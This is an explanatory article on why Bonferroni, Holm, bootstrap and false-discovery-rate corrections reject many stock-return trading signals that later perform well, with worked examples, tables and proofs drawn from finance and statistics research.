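# Why Bonferroni and false discovery rate corrections miss many signals that go on to work out of sample

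## Searching through many candidate signals

Multiple-testing corrections raise the standard of evidence when someone runs many statistical tests. They exist because anyone who tests enough useless ideas will find a few that look good by luck. The best known, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of mistaking even one useless idea for a real finding. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is roughly the share of reported findings that are false. Geneticists and brain-imaging researchers rely on these corrections, and financial economists have argued for years about how to apply them to stock returns.

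A higher standard also rejects signals that work, and in stock-return data the loss can be large. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, built 136,000 trading strategies and found that popular corrections rejected groups of strategies that later earned notable returns. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, but explaining them requires a few terms.

### Signals, strategies and tests

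A signal is a measurable quantity that might predict an outcome. In finance the outcome is usually a stock's future return, and the signal might be the company's ratio of debt to equity or the stock's return over the past year. Researchers often test a signal by building a long-short strategy. They rank all stocks on the signal, buy the ones at the top and sell short the ones at the bottom. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back cheaper.) The strategy's return is the top group's return minus the bottom group's, so a general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out. If the signal has nothing to do with future returns, the strategy's return should average about zero.

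Suppose such a strategy earned 4% a year on average over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 8% from year to year. The standard error, which measures how far a 20-year average typically differs from the true average, is 8% divided by the square root of 20, or about 1.8%. The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, here about 2.2. The p-value is the probability that a signal with no true effect would produce a t-statistic at least this far from zero in either direction. For this strategy it is about 2.5%, using the normal curve. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%, which requires a t-statistic more than about 2 from zero.

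The probability that a signal is useless depends both on its p-value and on how many signals in the pool were useless to begin with. People often mistake the p-value for this probability, but the number of useless signals in the pool can't be determined from a single p-value.

A null signal is one whose true effect is zero, and a real signal is one whose true effect is not zero, whether or not any test detects it. The hurdle is the t-statistic that a signal must exceed before a researcher declares a discovery. A null signal that clears the hurdle is a false discovery. A real signal that fails to clear it is a missed discovery. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, give a made-up example with 700 tests:

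| | Cleared the hurdle, published | Failed, unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null signals | 50 (false discoveries) | 500 | 550 |
| Real signals | 50 | 100 (missed discoveries) | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 600 | 700 |

If 50 of 100 published findings are false and another 100 real signals were never published, two thirds of the real signals have been missed. Harvey and colleagues explain that the usual statistical controls aim to reduce either the number of false discoveries (50) or their share of published findings (50 out of 100). Neither target includes the 100 missed discoveries, so a correction can meet its target while the number of missed discoveries grows.

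Power is the probability that a real signal of a given strength clears the hurdle. If the strategy above truly earns 4% a year, a new 20-year sample would give a t-statistic above 2 about 59% of the time, and above 3 only about 22% of the time.

### What luck produces

If a researcher tests 1,000 null signals at the 5% level, about 50 will look significant on average. This average doesn't depend on how the signals are related, but when they overlap, as accounting ratios do, the number of false positives varies more, with very few in one dataset and perhaps a hundred in another. If the signals are independent, the largest absolute t-statistic will typically be about 3.4, which in a single test would give a p-value below one in a thousand.

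White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares searching through many candidate signals to a newsletter scam. A swindler sends half of a mailing list a forecast that the market will rise next week, and the other half a forecast that it will fall. The next free issue goes only to the people who got the correct forecast, again split in half. If the list starts with 10,240 names, ten people will have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten weeks. The record looks superb to them, but it is worthless as evidence because they can't see the 10,230 people who received a wrong forecast.

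### Data mining bias

Data mining means searching data for interesting patterns. The search creates a bias in how good the chosen patterns look, and Chen and Dim derive it from one line:

measured performance = true performance + luck

For a signal that someone picks in advance, luck is as likely to help as to hurt, and it averages zero. A data miner, though, picks signals because their measured performance is high. There are two ways to get a high sum: high true performance and good luck. Choosing on the sum therefore selects for both. Write *r* for measured performance, *μ* for true performance and *ε* for luck, and the average over the selected signals is

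E(*r* | selected) = E(*μ* | selected) + E(*ε* | selected)

The last term is positive, so the winners' measured performance overstates their true performance. This overstatement is called data mining bias. It arises because mediocre signals usually far outnumber superb ones, so an extreme measurement is more likely to come from a weaker signal with good luck than from a stronger one with bad luck.

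Suppose 900 of 1,000 signals are null and 100 are real, with performance measured in t-statistics so that luck has a standard deviation of one. Each real signal has a true performance of 2, and a researcher keeps every signal that measures above 2. About 20 null signals and 50 real ones pass. Their measured performance averages 2.7, but their true performance averages only 1.4. Selection also inflates the real signals that pass, which measure about 2.8 on average instead of 2, because the real signals with bad luck fell below the cutoff.

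This effect also doesn't require a large search or a stock market. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. Its illustration, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, uses three options that are each truly worth zero, with independent estimation errors that have a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such options, the figure would be about 3.2.

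### Which signals are best, and how good they are

A search heavily contaminated by luck may still find useful signals. Chen and Dim separate the question of which strategies are best from the question of how well the best ones perform. Data mining bias makes the measured performance of the best strategies unreliable, but the search may still correctly identify which strategies are best.

Ranking strategies by raw measured performance can work even though the top measurements are biased upward, because a higher measurement still suggests higher true performance. Chen and Dim prove that this ranking selects exactly the same strategies as ranking on bias-corrected estimates if every strategy's performance is measured with the same amount of noise and all the strategies near the top come from families with the same spread of true performance. The top strategy may have a measured return of 10%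 a year and a true mean of 5%, but it is still the best choice available. The result can fail when some strategies are measured more precisely than others. A strategy with three spectacular years can outrank one with forty good years on average return, though the forty years are far better evidence. Using t-statistics removes much of that problem, since they already divide by the standard error. The ranking can also mislead when one family of signals is mostly null and another is mostly real, because a signal with a given t-statistic is then more likely to be real if it comes from the second family.

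A significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the true effect were zero. For a given set of t-statistics, a stricter correction raises the cutoff but leaves the ranking of the signals unchanged. Discarding every signal below the cutoff makes sense if a null signal would do serious harm, but someone who wants a portfolio of good bets may lose a lot by doing so. By contrast, shrinking each estimate toward the group average gives an estimate of how good each signal is.

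### What counts as an out-of-sample winner

In-sample data are the data a researcher used to choose a signal, and out-of-sample data are data that played no part in the choice. Luck in the in-sample data does not carry over, so the signal's out-of-sample performance is free of selection bias.

Harvey and colleagues call out-of-sample testing the cleanest way to rule out spurious findings when it is feasible, but they complain that it is slow. Although a researcher can hold back part of an existing dataset, other people have already studied those years, and their results may have influenced the choice of signal. A genuine test needs future data, often years of it. Chen and Dim partly avoid this problem by generating strategies mechanically, instead of collecting ones already known to have worked, and by selecting strategies each year using only earlier returns.

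Even with clean data, one later year's return is very weak evidence of whether a strategy works, so labelling individual strategies as winners on that basis would again mostly reflect luck. The strategy with a true mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 8% loses money in about 31% of years. A null strategy with the same volatility makes money in half of all years and beats 4% in about 31%.

Studies therefore average over groups of strategies. Each year, and separately for each family of strategies, Chen and Dim sort the strategies into 20 equal-sized groups by their average return over the previous 20 years. They hold every strategy in a group in equal amounts for the next year, then average each group's returns across years. Because strategies tend to move together, grouping reduces noise less than it would if they were independent. With 100 strategies like the one above and a correlation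 of 0.1 between each pair, the noise in one year's group return falls from 8% to about 2.6%, compared with 0.8% for independent strategies. Averaging over 20 such years reduces it to about 0.6%, which is small enough to tell a 3% return from zero.

So an "out-of-sample winner" in this literature is usually a group with a notable average return. The average doesn't show which signals in the group are real. If a group earns 3% a year, every strategy in it may truly earn 3%, or half may earn 6% and the other half nothing. A correction that excludes a winning group therefore misses something valuable on average, but that fact alone doesn't show how many real signals it missed.

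### How finance came to worry

The worry goes back at least to 1933, when, as White recounts, Alfred Cowles used simulations to check whether investment advisers did better than chance. In 1970 Michael Jensen and George Bennington wrote that, with enough computer time, they could surely find a trading rule that worked on a table of random numbers, as long as they could test it on the same table. Economists came to call this problem data snooping. Lo and MacKinlay (1990), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, brought it to a wide audience and showed that tests can mislead badly when researchers sort stocks into portfolios by a characteristic, such as company size, that earlier data had already suggested. Lo (1994), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Financial Analysis*, explained that finance is especially exposed because so many people study the same few datasets.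 In an often-repeated joke about the problem, the money manager David Leinweber searched a United Nations CD-ROM and found that the best predictor of the S&P 500 stock index was butter production in Bangladesh.

Data snooping can happen without anyone intending it. Over a century, investors try thousands of rules and remember only the successful ones, so even a careful researcher who tests a handful of famous rules is testing rules already selected from a much larger search. In 1992, William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 rules for timing the Dow Jones Industrial Average on data from 1897 to 1986, and every one beat holding cash. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) tested those rules as part of a set of 7,846, using White's Reality Check. This test reshuffles blocks of the historical returns many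 times, removes each rule's average advantage, and records how well the luckiest rule does in each reshuffled history. To pass, the best rule in the real data has to beat nearly all of those results.

On S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned almost 10% a year. Its p-value was 0.04 in isolation and 0.90 after adjusting for the search. The same three economists, Sullivan, Timmermann and White, tested 9,452 calendar rules in *The Dangers of Data-Driven Inference* (1998). The best rule over 100 years was to stay out of the market on Mondays, which earned 8.66% a year against 4.63% for the market. Adjusting for the search raised its p-value from below 0.002 to 0.24. The adjusted p-value was already above 0.10 after only 29 day-of-the-week rules.

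On the Dow, the best rule through 1986 bought and sold according to a five-day moving average of prices, and it passed the Reality Check with a p-value below 0.002. Over the next ten years it earned 2.8% a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sullivan and colleagues thought it unlikely that the crash of October 1987, or a still larger set of rules that included forgotten ones, could explain this. Their remaining explanation was that cheaper trading and more liquid markets had removed a pattern that once existed. In any out-of-sample test in finance, a signal can fail because it was null all along or because the market changed, and correcting for the size of the search protects only against the first.

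By 2011 there were so many supposed predictors that Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*, spoke of a "zoo of new factors". A factor is, loosely, a variable that helps explain why some stocks earn more than others. Harvey and colleagues then catalogued 316 factors from 313 papers, and thought researchers had surely tried many more that failed and were never published. They concluded that a t-statistic of 2.0 was no longer enough and that a newly discovered factor should exceed 3.0.

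## Bonferroni and other controls on any false discovery

A researcher who tests ten independent null signals at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false discovery. With 100 null signals, the chance is above 99%. The probability of at least one false discovery in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate (FWER). The Bonferroni correction and related methods keep this rate below a chosen level α, usually 5%. A set of tests with one false discovery counts the same toward the FWER as a set with a hundred.

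### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, N, so a signal counts as a discovery only if its p-value is at most α/N. With 1,000 signals and α = 5%, that threshold is 0.005%. To prove that this keeps the probability of any false discovery at or below α, suppose N₀ of the N signals are null.

1. Each null signal has at most an α/N chance of a p-value that low.
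2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so FWER ≤ N₀ × α/N ≤ α.

The second line holds however the events are related, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the signals are correlated. The sum N₀ × α/N is also the expected number of false discoveries. Bonferroni therefore allows, on average, at most one false discovery per 20 searches, even if each search covers 136,000 signals.

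The same proof shows that Bonferroni can be stricter than it needs to be. The true FWER is at most α times the share of signals that are null, as Hemerik (2026) explains in the textbook *Multiple Testing*. If half the signals are real, a researcher who was willing to accept an FWER of 5% gets one of at most 2.5%. Strong positive correlation between the tests also makes the correction too strict, because false discoveries then tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is smaller than the sum of their individual chances.

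If nearly all the signals are null and independent, the slack almost disappears, and the FWER is about 4.9%. Harvey and colleagues call Bonferroni "too stringent", but in this case the stringency comes from the goal of avoiding any error at all, and a better formula could not remove much of it.

Šidák's version makes the cutoff exact for independent tests. The chance that N independent null signals all have p-values above a cutoff *c* is (1 − *c*)^N. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives *c* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For ten tests the cutoff is 0.512% instead of 0.5%, and for 136,000 tests the t-statistic hurdle is only about 0.005 lower. Šidák's cutoff can be too lenient when p-values are negatively related, while Bonferroni's never is, however the p-values are related.

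### Holm's step-down procedure

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure can yield more discoveries than Bonferroni under the same assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), the next with α/(N − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that signal and all later ones fail.

Although the cutoff relaxes along the way, the probability of accepting any null signal is still at most α. By the Bonferroni argument, every null signal has a p-value above α/N₀ with probability at least 1 − α. When that holds, the procedure can have accepted at most the N − N₀ real signals before it reaches its first null signal. The cutoff at that point is therefore no higher than α/N₀, and the null signal fails.

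Harvey and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten hypothetical t-statistics, chosen to resemble those that researchers report for stock-return factors. Each would be significant if tested alone.

| Rank | t-statistic | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.34 | below 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 4.56 | below 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 3.43 | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.63% |
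| 4 | 2.75 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.84% | 0.50% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 7 | 2.49 | 1.28% | 0.50% | 1.25% |
| 8 | 2.21 | 2.71% | 0.50% | 1.67% |
| 9 | 2.17 | 3.00% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 4.66% | 0.50% | 5.00% |

Bonferroni keeps three discoveries and Holm keeps four. The fifth signal misses Holm's cutoff by a hundredth of a percentage point. The sixth would have met its own cutoff, but the procedure has already stopped. (A control on the false discovery rate, the subject of the next section, keeps six.)

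In 1988, Yosef Hochberg proposed applying Holm's cutoffs in reverse order. The researcher starts with the largest p-value and works down until one meets its cutoff, then accepts that signal and all those with smaller p-values. Here the largest p-value, 4.66%, is below its 5% cutoff, so all ten signals pass, six more than with Holm's procedure. Hochberg's procedure still limits the FWER to 5%, but only if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

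Holm's procedure passes every signal that Bonferroni passes, and sometimes more. It helps most when many signals are real and strong, but it can't help much in a large search. If half of 136,000 signals had already passed, the t-statistic hurdle for the next one would be only 0.13 lower than Bonferroni's.

### Bootstrapping the largest t-statistic

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are related, so their hurdles have to be high enough for the worst case. If 10,000 signals consisted of ten independent signals copied 1,000 times each, a t-statistic hurdle of about 2.8 would be enough, but Bonferroni would still set it at 4.6. Real trading strategies are rarely exact copies, but many overlap heavily.

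The Reality Check that White designed takes this overlap into account, because it uses a bootstrap: artificial histories drawn at random from the real one. It asks only whether the best strategy beats a benchmark, however, and a researcher usually wants to know which others do too. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, extended it to answer that question. With t-statistics, their method works as follows:

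1. Draw blocks of consecutive months at random from the historical returns to make an artificial history of the same length. Use the same months for every strategy, so that strategies that moved together still do.
2. For each strategy, subtract its actual historical average from its average in the artificial history, and divide by the standard error. The subtraction removes the strategy's own performance and leaves only luck. Record the largest result across all strategies.
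3. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The hurdle is the value that only 5% of these recorded maximums exceed.
4. Declare every strategy above the hurdle a discovery. Then compute a new hurdle from the remaining strategies, and continue until no more pass.

Romano and Wolf simulated 40 strategies, 20 of which truly beat the benchmark, with 100 observations each and an FWER limit of 10%. On average, the method found 7.8 of the 20 when the strategies were uncorrelated, and 9.0 when they formed two groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and −0.2 between groups. Stopping after the first hurdle would have reduced these figures to 7.4 and 8.5. Using the correlations helped, but the method still missed more than half of the real outperformers.

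The bootstrap can also set a higher hurdle than Bonferroni. Romano and Wolf applied it to 105 hedge funds with complete monthly records from January 1992 to March 2004, to see which had beaten the risk-free interest rate. Six funds exceeded the first hurdle, a t-statistic of 5.25, and a seventh passed in the second step. A one-sided Bonferroni test with p-values from the normal curve would have required about 3.3, which at least ten funds exceeded. Hedge fund returns are often correlated from one month to the next, which can make the normal curve a poor guide to the largest t-statistic. When Romano and Wolf treated the months as independent, their method accepted 34 funds. Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related to each other, provided each p-value is correct.

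No funds passed when the same method was applied to average returns instead of t-statistics. The most volatile fund had a standard error 22 times that of the least volatile, so a few very volatile funds determined the highest average return that luck could produce. Removing the five most volatile funds lowered the hurdle from 2.12% to 1.48% a month, and one fund then passed. Using t-statistics largely removes this problem because they divide each average by its standard error.

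The bootstrap also needs the full return history of every strategy anyone tried, including the failures. Those histories are mostly unavailable for published research. Bonferroni needs only the number of strategies tried, or a reasonable guess at it.

### How the hurdle grows with the search

The Sharpe ratio of a long-short strategy is its mean return divided by its standard deviation. The expected t-statistic is the true annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, because the standard error of the mean shrinks with that square root. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.67, such as one earning 5.4% a year with a standard deviation of 8%, has an expected t-statistic of 3 after 20 years. Its actual t-statistic varies around 3 with a standard deviation of about one.

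The table gives the two-sided 5% Bonferroni hurdle for searches of different sizes, and the probability that this strategy clears it, using the normal curve.

| Signals tested | Hurdle | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 58% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 6% |
| 136,000 | 5.1 | 2% |

Going from 1,000 signals to 10,000 raises the hurdle by only half a point, but that is a lot when luck moves the t-statistic by only about one point. At a hurdle of 5.1, the strategy passes only if its luck is more than two standard deviations above average, even though it is a good strategy with 20 years of data.

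To restore the 85% chance of detection among 136,000 candidates, the researcher would need about 83 years of returns instead of 20, which is longer than most stock datasets cover. With only 20 years of returns, the strategy would need a true Sharpe ratio of about 1.37, which few strategies have.

### Why unrelated candidates raise the bar

Suppose this strategy is one of ten that a researcher tests, and it passes with a t-statistic of exactly 3. If a colleague then adds 990 signals built from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the hurdle rises to 4.1 and the strategy fails, even though its returns, standard error and 20 years of history have not changed.

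These corrections limit the chance of even one false discovery across the whole set of signals. Each ticker signal adds another chance of a false discovery, so every signal must pass a stricter test to keep the total chance at 5%. That makes sense for someone asking whether the best of 1,000 results could be luck, but much less sense for judging one strategy.

The probability that a signal with a given t-statistic is real depends on the proportion of null signals and the strength of the real ones, but Bonferroni uses only the number of signals. If 10% of signals are real in both a pool of 100 and a pool of 100,000, and the real signals are equally strong, a signal with a t-statistic of 3 is just as likely to be real in either pool. Bonferroni sets a hurdle of 3.5 for the smaller pool and 5.0 for the larger one.

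A researcher with a good reason to favour one signal can give it a lower hurdle by dividing α unequally before looking at the data. If that signal got half of the 5% and 136,000 others shared the rest, its hurdle would be only 2.2, and the strategy above would have a 78% chance of passing. The hurdle for the others would rise from 5.1 to 5.2. Harvey and colleagues similarly suggest that a factor derived from theory should face a lower hurdle than one found by searching. Neither idea helps a researcher who generated the signals mechanically and has no reason to favour any of them.

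### What the guarantee provides

Bonferroni is a simple correction, yet its guarantee holds for any pattern of correlation and any number of real signals, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate either one. Most methods that find more signals need additional information or assumptions, which may be wrong. The most powerful test that controls the FWER is also hard to find. In *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control*, Dubey and Huo (2025) developed a fast way to compute it, but only for three hypotheses at a time. They call FWER control a "gold standard" when any false discovery is costly, as it can be when a clinical trial tests several outcomes.

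The guarantee also holds after further selection. If the whole list of discoveries contains no errors, no part of it does either, so an investor can pick three favourites from the list without a new correction.

As Hemerik points out, a 5% FWER doesn't mean that a reported discovery has a 95% chance of being real. If every signal in the pool is null, any discovery is false, even though discoveries are rare. Hemerik also notes that a missed discovery is in a sense not an error, because a signal that fails to clear the hurdle isn't declared null. The logic is fair, but an investor who trades only the signals that pass still loses the returns on the others.

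One way to relax the guarantee is to tolerate a few errors. Multiplying Bonferroni's cutoff by *k* limits the probability of *k* or more false discoveries to α. With 136,000 signals and *k* = 10, the hurdle falls from 5.1 to 4.6, and the strategy's chance of detection rises from 2% to about 5%, which is still very low. The allowance also stays the same however many discoveries there are, so nine errors, which would hardly matter in a list of 1,000, could make up most of a list of twelve.

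## Controls on the share of discoveries that are false

An error limit that grows with the number of discoveries avoids this problem. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of discoveries that are false, so if nine of twelve discoveries are false, the FDP is 75%. If a search produces no discoveries, its FDP is zero by convention.

Nobody can observe the FDP of a real search, because nobody knows which discoveries are false. But a researcher can limit its expected value, which is called the false discovery rate (FDR). This is the average FDP over many imaginary repetitions of the search, with the same signals but new random noise in the data each time.

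Harvey and colleagues show that the FDR can't exceed the FWER. The FDP is at most 100% and is above zero only when at least one discovery is false, so its average, the FDR, can't exceed the probability of at least one false discovery, the FWER. Bonferroni at 5% therefore also keeps the FDR at or below 5%. If every signal is null, the two rates are equal, because any discovery makes the FDP 100%. Controlling the FDR allows more errors than controlling the FWER only when some real signals also pass.

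### One formula for three procedures

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the procedure that made the FDR popular. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 signals and 540 of them have t-statistics more than 3.0 from zero. A null signal has a 0.27% chance of being that far from zero, so even if all 10,000 were null, about 27 would be on average, which is 5% of the 540 discoveries. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets the hurdle at the lowest value where this percentage is no higher than a chosen limit, *q*.

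Chen and Dim write this procedure and two of its relatives in the same form. Each one picks the lowest hurdle *h* at which

[null tail beyond *h* ÷ observed share beyond *h*] × *c* ≤ *q*

The null tail is the probability that a null signal's t-statistic is more than *h* from zero. The observed share is the fraction of all tested signals that are that far out. Only the constant *c* differs:

- Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) use *c* = 1.
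- Theorem 1.3 of Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli (2001) uses *c* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of signals.
- John Storey (2002) uses an estimate of the share of signals that are null.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a discovery is null equals the ratio in brackets times the share of all signals that are null, so the natural value for *c* is the null share. Benjamini and Hochberg set *c* to 1, the highest the null share could be. Storey estimates the null share from the small t-statistics, where null signals are most common. About 68% of null signals have a t-statistic within 1 of zero. If only 38% of the signals in a search do, the null share is at most about 0.38 ÷ 0.68, or 0.56. The estimate tends to be too high because some real signals also have t-statistics near zero, either because they are weak or by chance.

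The Benjamini-Yekutieli constant is above 1 in any search with more than one signal. Chen (2018) points out in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* that with 300 tests the constant is about 6.3, as if 630% of the signals were null. But Benjamini and Yekutieli intended the constant as a safety margin for correlated signals, not as an estimate of the null share.

According to Chen, Benjamini and Hochberg's 1989 draft estimated the null share from a graph, and they switched to the worst-case assumption, *c* = 1, after years of rejections from journals. They published the original version in 2000.

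Most textbooks describe the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with p-values. The researcher sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *q* × *k*/*N*, and accepts the first *k* signals. This is the same rule, because when the hurdle is set at the *k*th signal, the null tail is that signal's p-value and the observed share is *k*/*N*. For the ten t-statistics in the previous section, the largest p-value is 4.66% and its cutoff is 5%, so all ten signals pass. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version divides every cutoff by 2.93 and keeps six.

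### How much the constant matters

Chen and Dim's data include 29,314 accounting strategies that hold stocks in equal amounts. For a search of this size, the Benjamini-Yekutieli constant is about 10.9. To see its effect, suppose the t-statistics follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, instead of the 1 that luck alone would produce. About 38% of them then fall between -1 and 1, which makes Storey's estimate 0.56. The table shows the largest ratio each procedure allows and the resulting hurdle.

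| Procedure | *c* | *q* | Largest ratio allowed | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey | 0.56 | 10% | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 10.9 | 5% | 0.0046 | 3.6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 10.9 | 1% | 0.0009 | 4.1 |
| Bonferroni (5% FWER) | | | | 4.8 |

The largest ratio allowed differs by a factor of nearly 200 between the top row and Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1%. The choice of *q* accounts for a factor of 10, and the constant for a factor of about 19. About 35% of the signals pass Storey's hurdle, compared with about 4% for Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1%. Both procedures control the false discovery rate, so readers learn very little about how strict a study was from the statement "we controlled the FDR".

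Storey's hurdle is even slightly below the conventional 1.96 for a single test. Such a low hurdle may be reasonable, because a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 could arise without any null signals if the signals' true strengths varied around zero. None of the discoveries would then be false, and even Storey's hurdle would be higher than necessary.

### When Benjamini-Yekutieli is stricter than Bonferroni

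FDR control can be stricter than Bonferroni, although people usually describe it as the more lenient method. With *N* strategies, Bonferroni at 5% accepts a signal whose p-value is at most 0.05/*N*. Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1% accepts *k* signals if the *k*th lowest p-value is at most 0.01 × *k*/(*N* × *c*), where *c* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. The second cutoff is lower until *k* reaches 5*c*, which is about 54 for 29,314 strategies. If only one of those strategies stands out, it needs a t-statistic of about 5.5 under Benjamini-Yekutieli, compared with 4.8 under Bonferroni.

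Part of the gap comes from comparing a 1% limit with a 5% limit. With both limits at 5%, Benjamini-Yekutieli is still stricter than Bonferroni until it has made about 11 discoveries. In that range it has no advantage over Bonferroni, which also limits the FDR to 5% under any pattern of correlation and limits the FWER as well.

Harvey and colleagues chose a 1% limit for their main results, reasoning that FDR control is weaker than FWER control and so needs a smaller limit. They also noted that Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would accept every published factor if all of them had p-values below 5%, as it accepts all ten t-statistics in the example. This problem arises because journals seldom publish failed tests, which makes the share of published results beyond any hurdle too high. A larger *c* or a smaller *q* raises the hurdle, as it should, but neither measures how many failed tests are missing.

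### More candidates need not mean a higher hurdle

The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction does not have to, because its formula contains only two fractions and neither has to change when the pool grows. Its strictness depends on the mix of signals in the pool.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 signals, 10% are real, and each real signal has an expected t-statistic of 3. A researcher then adds 9,000 more candidates. The Benjamini-Hochberg hurdles below are large-sample values.

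| Candidates added | Benjamini-Hochberg hurdle, 5% | Bonferroni hurdle, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 9,000 with the same mix | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 9,000 null signals | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 9,000 real signals, equally strong | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Adding null signals to the tests increases the expected number of false discoveries by a larger proportion than the total number of discoveries, so the hurdle has to rise. If the added signals are real, the list gains true discoveries and the same number of errors is a smaller share of it. The ticker-symbol signals from the previous section would therefore still raise the hurdle for a good strategy under FDR control, which is a reason not to mix families of signals that differ greatly in quality.

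Chen gives a similar example. Of 1,000 null signals, about 50 pass the conventional hurdle of 1.96 by luck. If 1,000 real signals are added and 950 of them pass, the list grows to 1,000 discoveries with the same 50 errors, so the FDR is 5% and the hurdle needs no change. Chen proves that, when the researcher knows the null share, holding the FDR at 5% requires a hurdle above 1.96 if the null share is larger than the share of all t-statistics beyond 1.96, and allows a lower hurdle if it is smaller. Benjamini-Hochberg never allows a hurdle below 1.96, because it always sets the null share to 1. In Chen's example, it would put the FDR at 10% and raise the hurdle.

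The history of published factors fits this pattern. Harvey and colleagues recalculated each hurdle as the list of factors grew. Bonferroni's rose from 1.96 to 3.78 by 2012, and they projected 4.00 for 2032. The Benjamini-Yekutieli hurdle at 1% moved up and down before 2000 and then settled at about 3.39. When they allowed for unpublished factors, which they estimated at 71% of all factors tried, the Benjamini-Yekutieli hurdle rose to 3.68. The term *c* in Benjamini-Yekutieli always grows with the number of signals tested, but slowly, from 6.3 with 300 signals to 10.9 with 29,314.

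### The dispute over correlated signals

How large *c* should be depends on how the signals move together. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent signals, their procedure keeps the FDR at or below *q* times the null share. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended this to a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a higher p-value for any null signal never makes high p-values for the other signals less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed test statistics meet this condition if no correlation is negative.

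Long-short strategies don't easily meet the condition of positive dependence. A researcher who is willing to buy or sell either end of a ranking needs a two-sided test, which makes the condition much harder to verify. Many strategies are also negatively correlated with one another.

Theorem 1.3 covers every possible pattern of dependence, and a short argument shows where its constant comes from.

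1. A false discovery in a list of *k* discoveries adds 1/*k* to the FDP.
2. Divide the range of small p-values into slots of width *q*/*N*. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a null signal in the *k*th slot passes only if the list has at least *k* discoveries, so it adds at most 1/*k*.
3. A null signal lands in each slot with probability *q*/*N*. Over all the slots, it adds at most (*q*/*N*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) to the FDR.
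4. Summing over all null signals gives *q* × the null share × *c*.

Benjamini-Hochberg can therefore exceed its limit by at most a factor of *c*, and dividing *q* by *c* in advance keeps the FDR within the limit. The FDR reaches this bound only if the list is as short as possible every time a null signal passes, with one discovery if the signal's p-value falls in the lowest slot, two if it falls in the next, and so on. Such patterns exist, but the known ones are far from normally distributed (Shang and Guo, 2026, *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*).

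Harvey and colleagues chose Theorem 1.3 because it needs no assumption about dependence. Their factors overlap, since several have the stock price in the denominator and four are versions of the same volatility measure. They admit that the theorem yields too few discoveries if the tests are independent or positively dependent, but they thought that leaving out unpublished tests had the opposite effect.

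Chen and Dim reject as false the statement that Benjamini-Hochberg is valid only under independence or positive dependence. Storey and two colleagues proved in 2004 that FDR control also holds in large samples under weak dependence. Weak dependence means that as the number of signals grows, the share of null signals beyond any given hurdle approaches the share that the normal curve predicts. Chen and Dim also quote Benjamini and Yekutieli's own verdict that Theorem 1.3 is "very often unneeded, and yields too conservative of a procedure."

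Chen and Dim are mathematically right that "only" goes too far. But the guarantee they cite is weaker than the one it replaces, because it holds in the limit as the number of signals grows, and not exactly for any particular number. Whether dependence is weak also varies with the data. Chen reports that correlations among about 200 published predictors cluster around zero, but thousands of ratios built from the same 242 accounting variables may be more correlated.

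For about twenty years, many statisticians thought the question hardly mattered in practice, because simulations suggested that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Chen cites this evidence in favour of the procedure. In July 2026, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved the conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample and the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked them.

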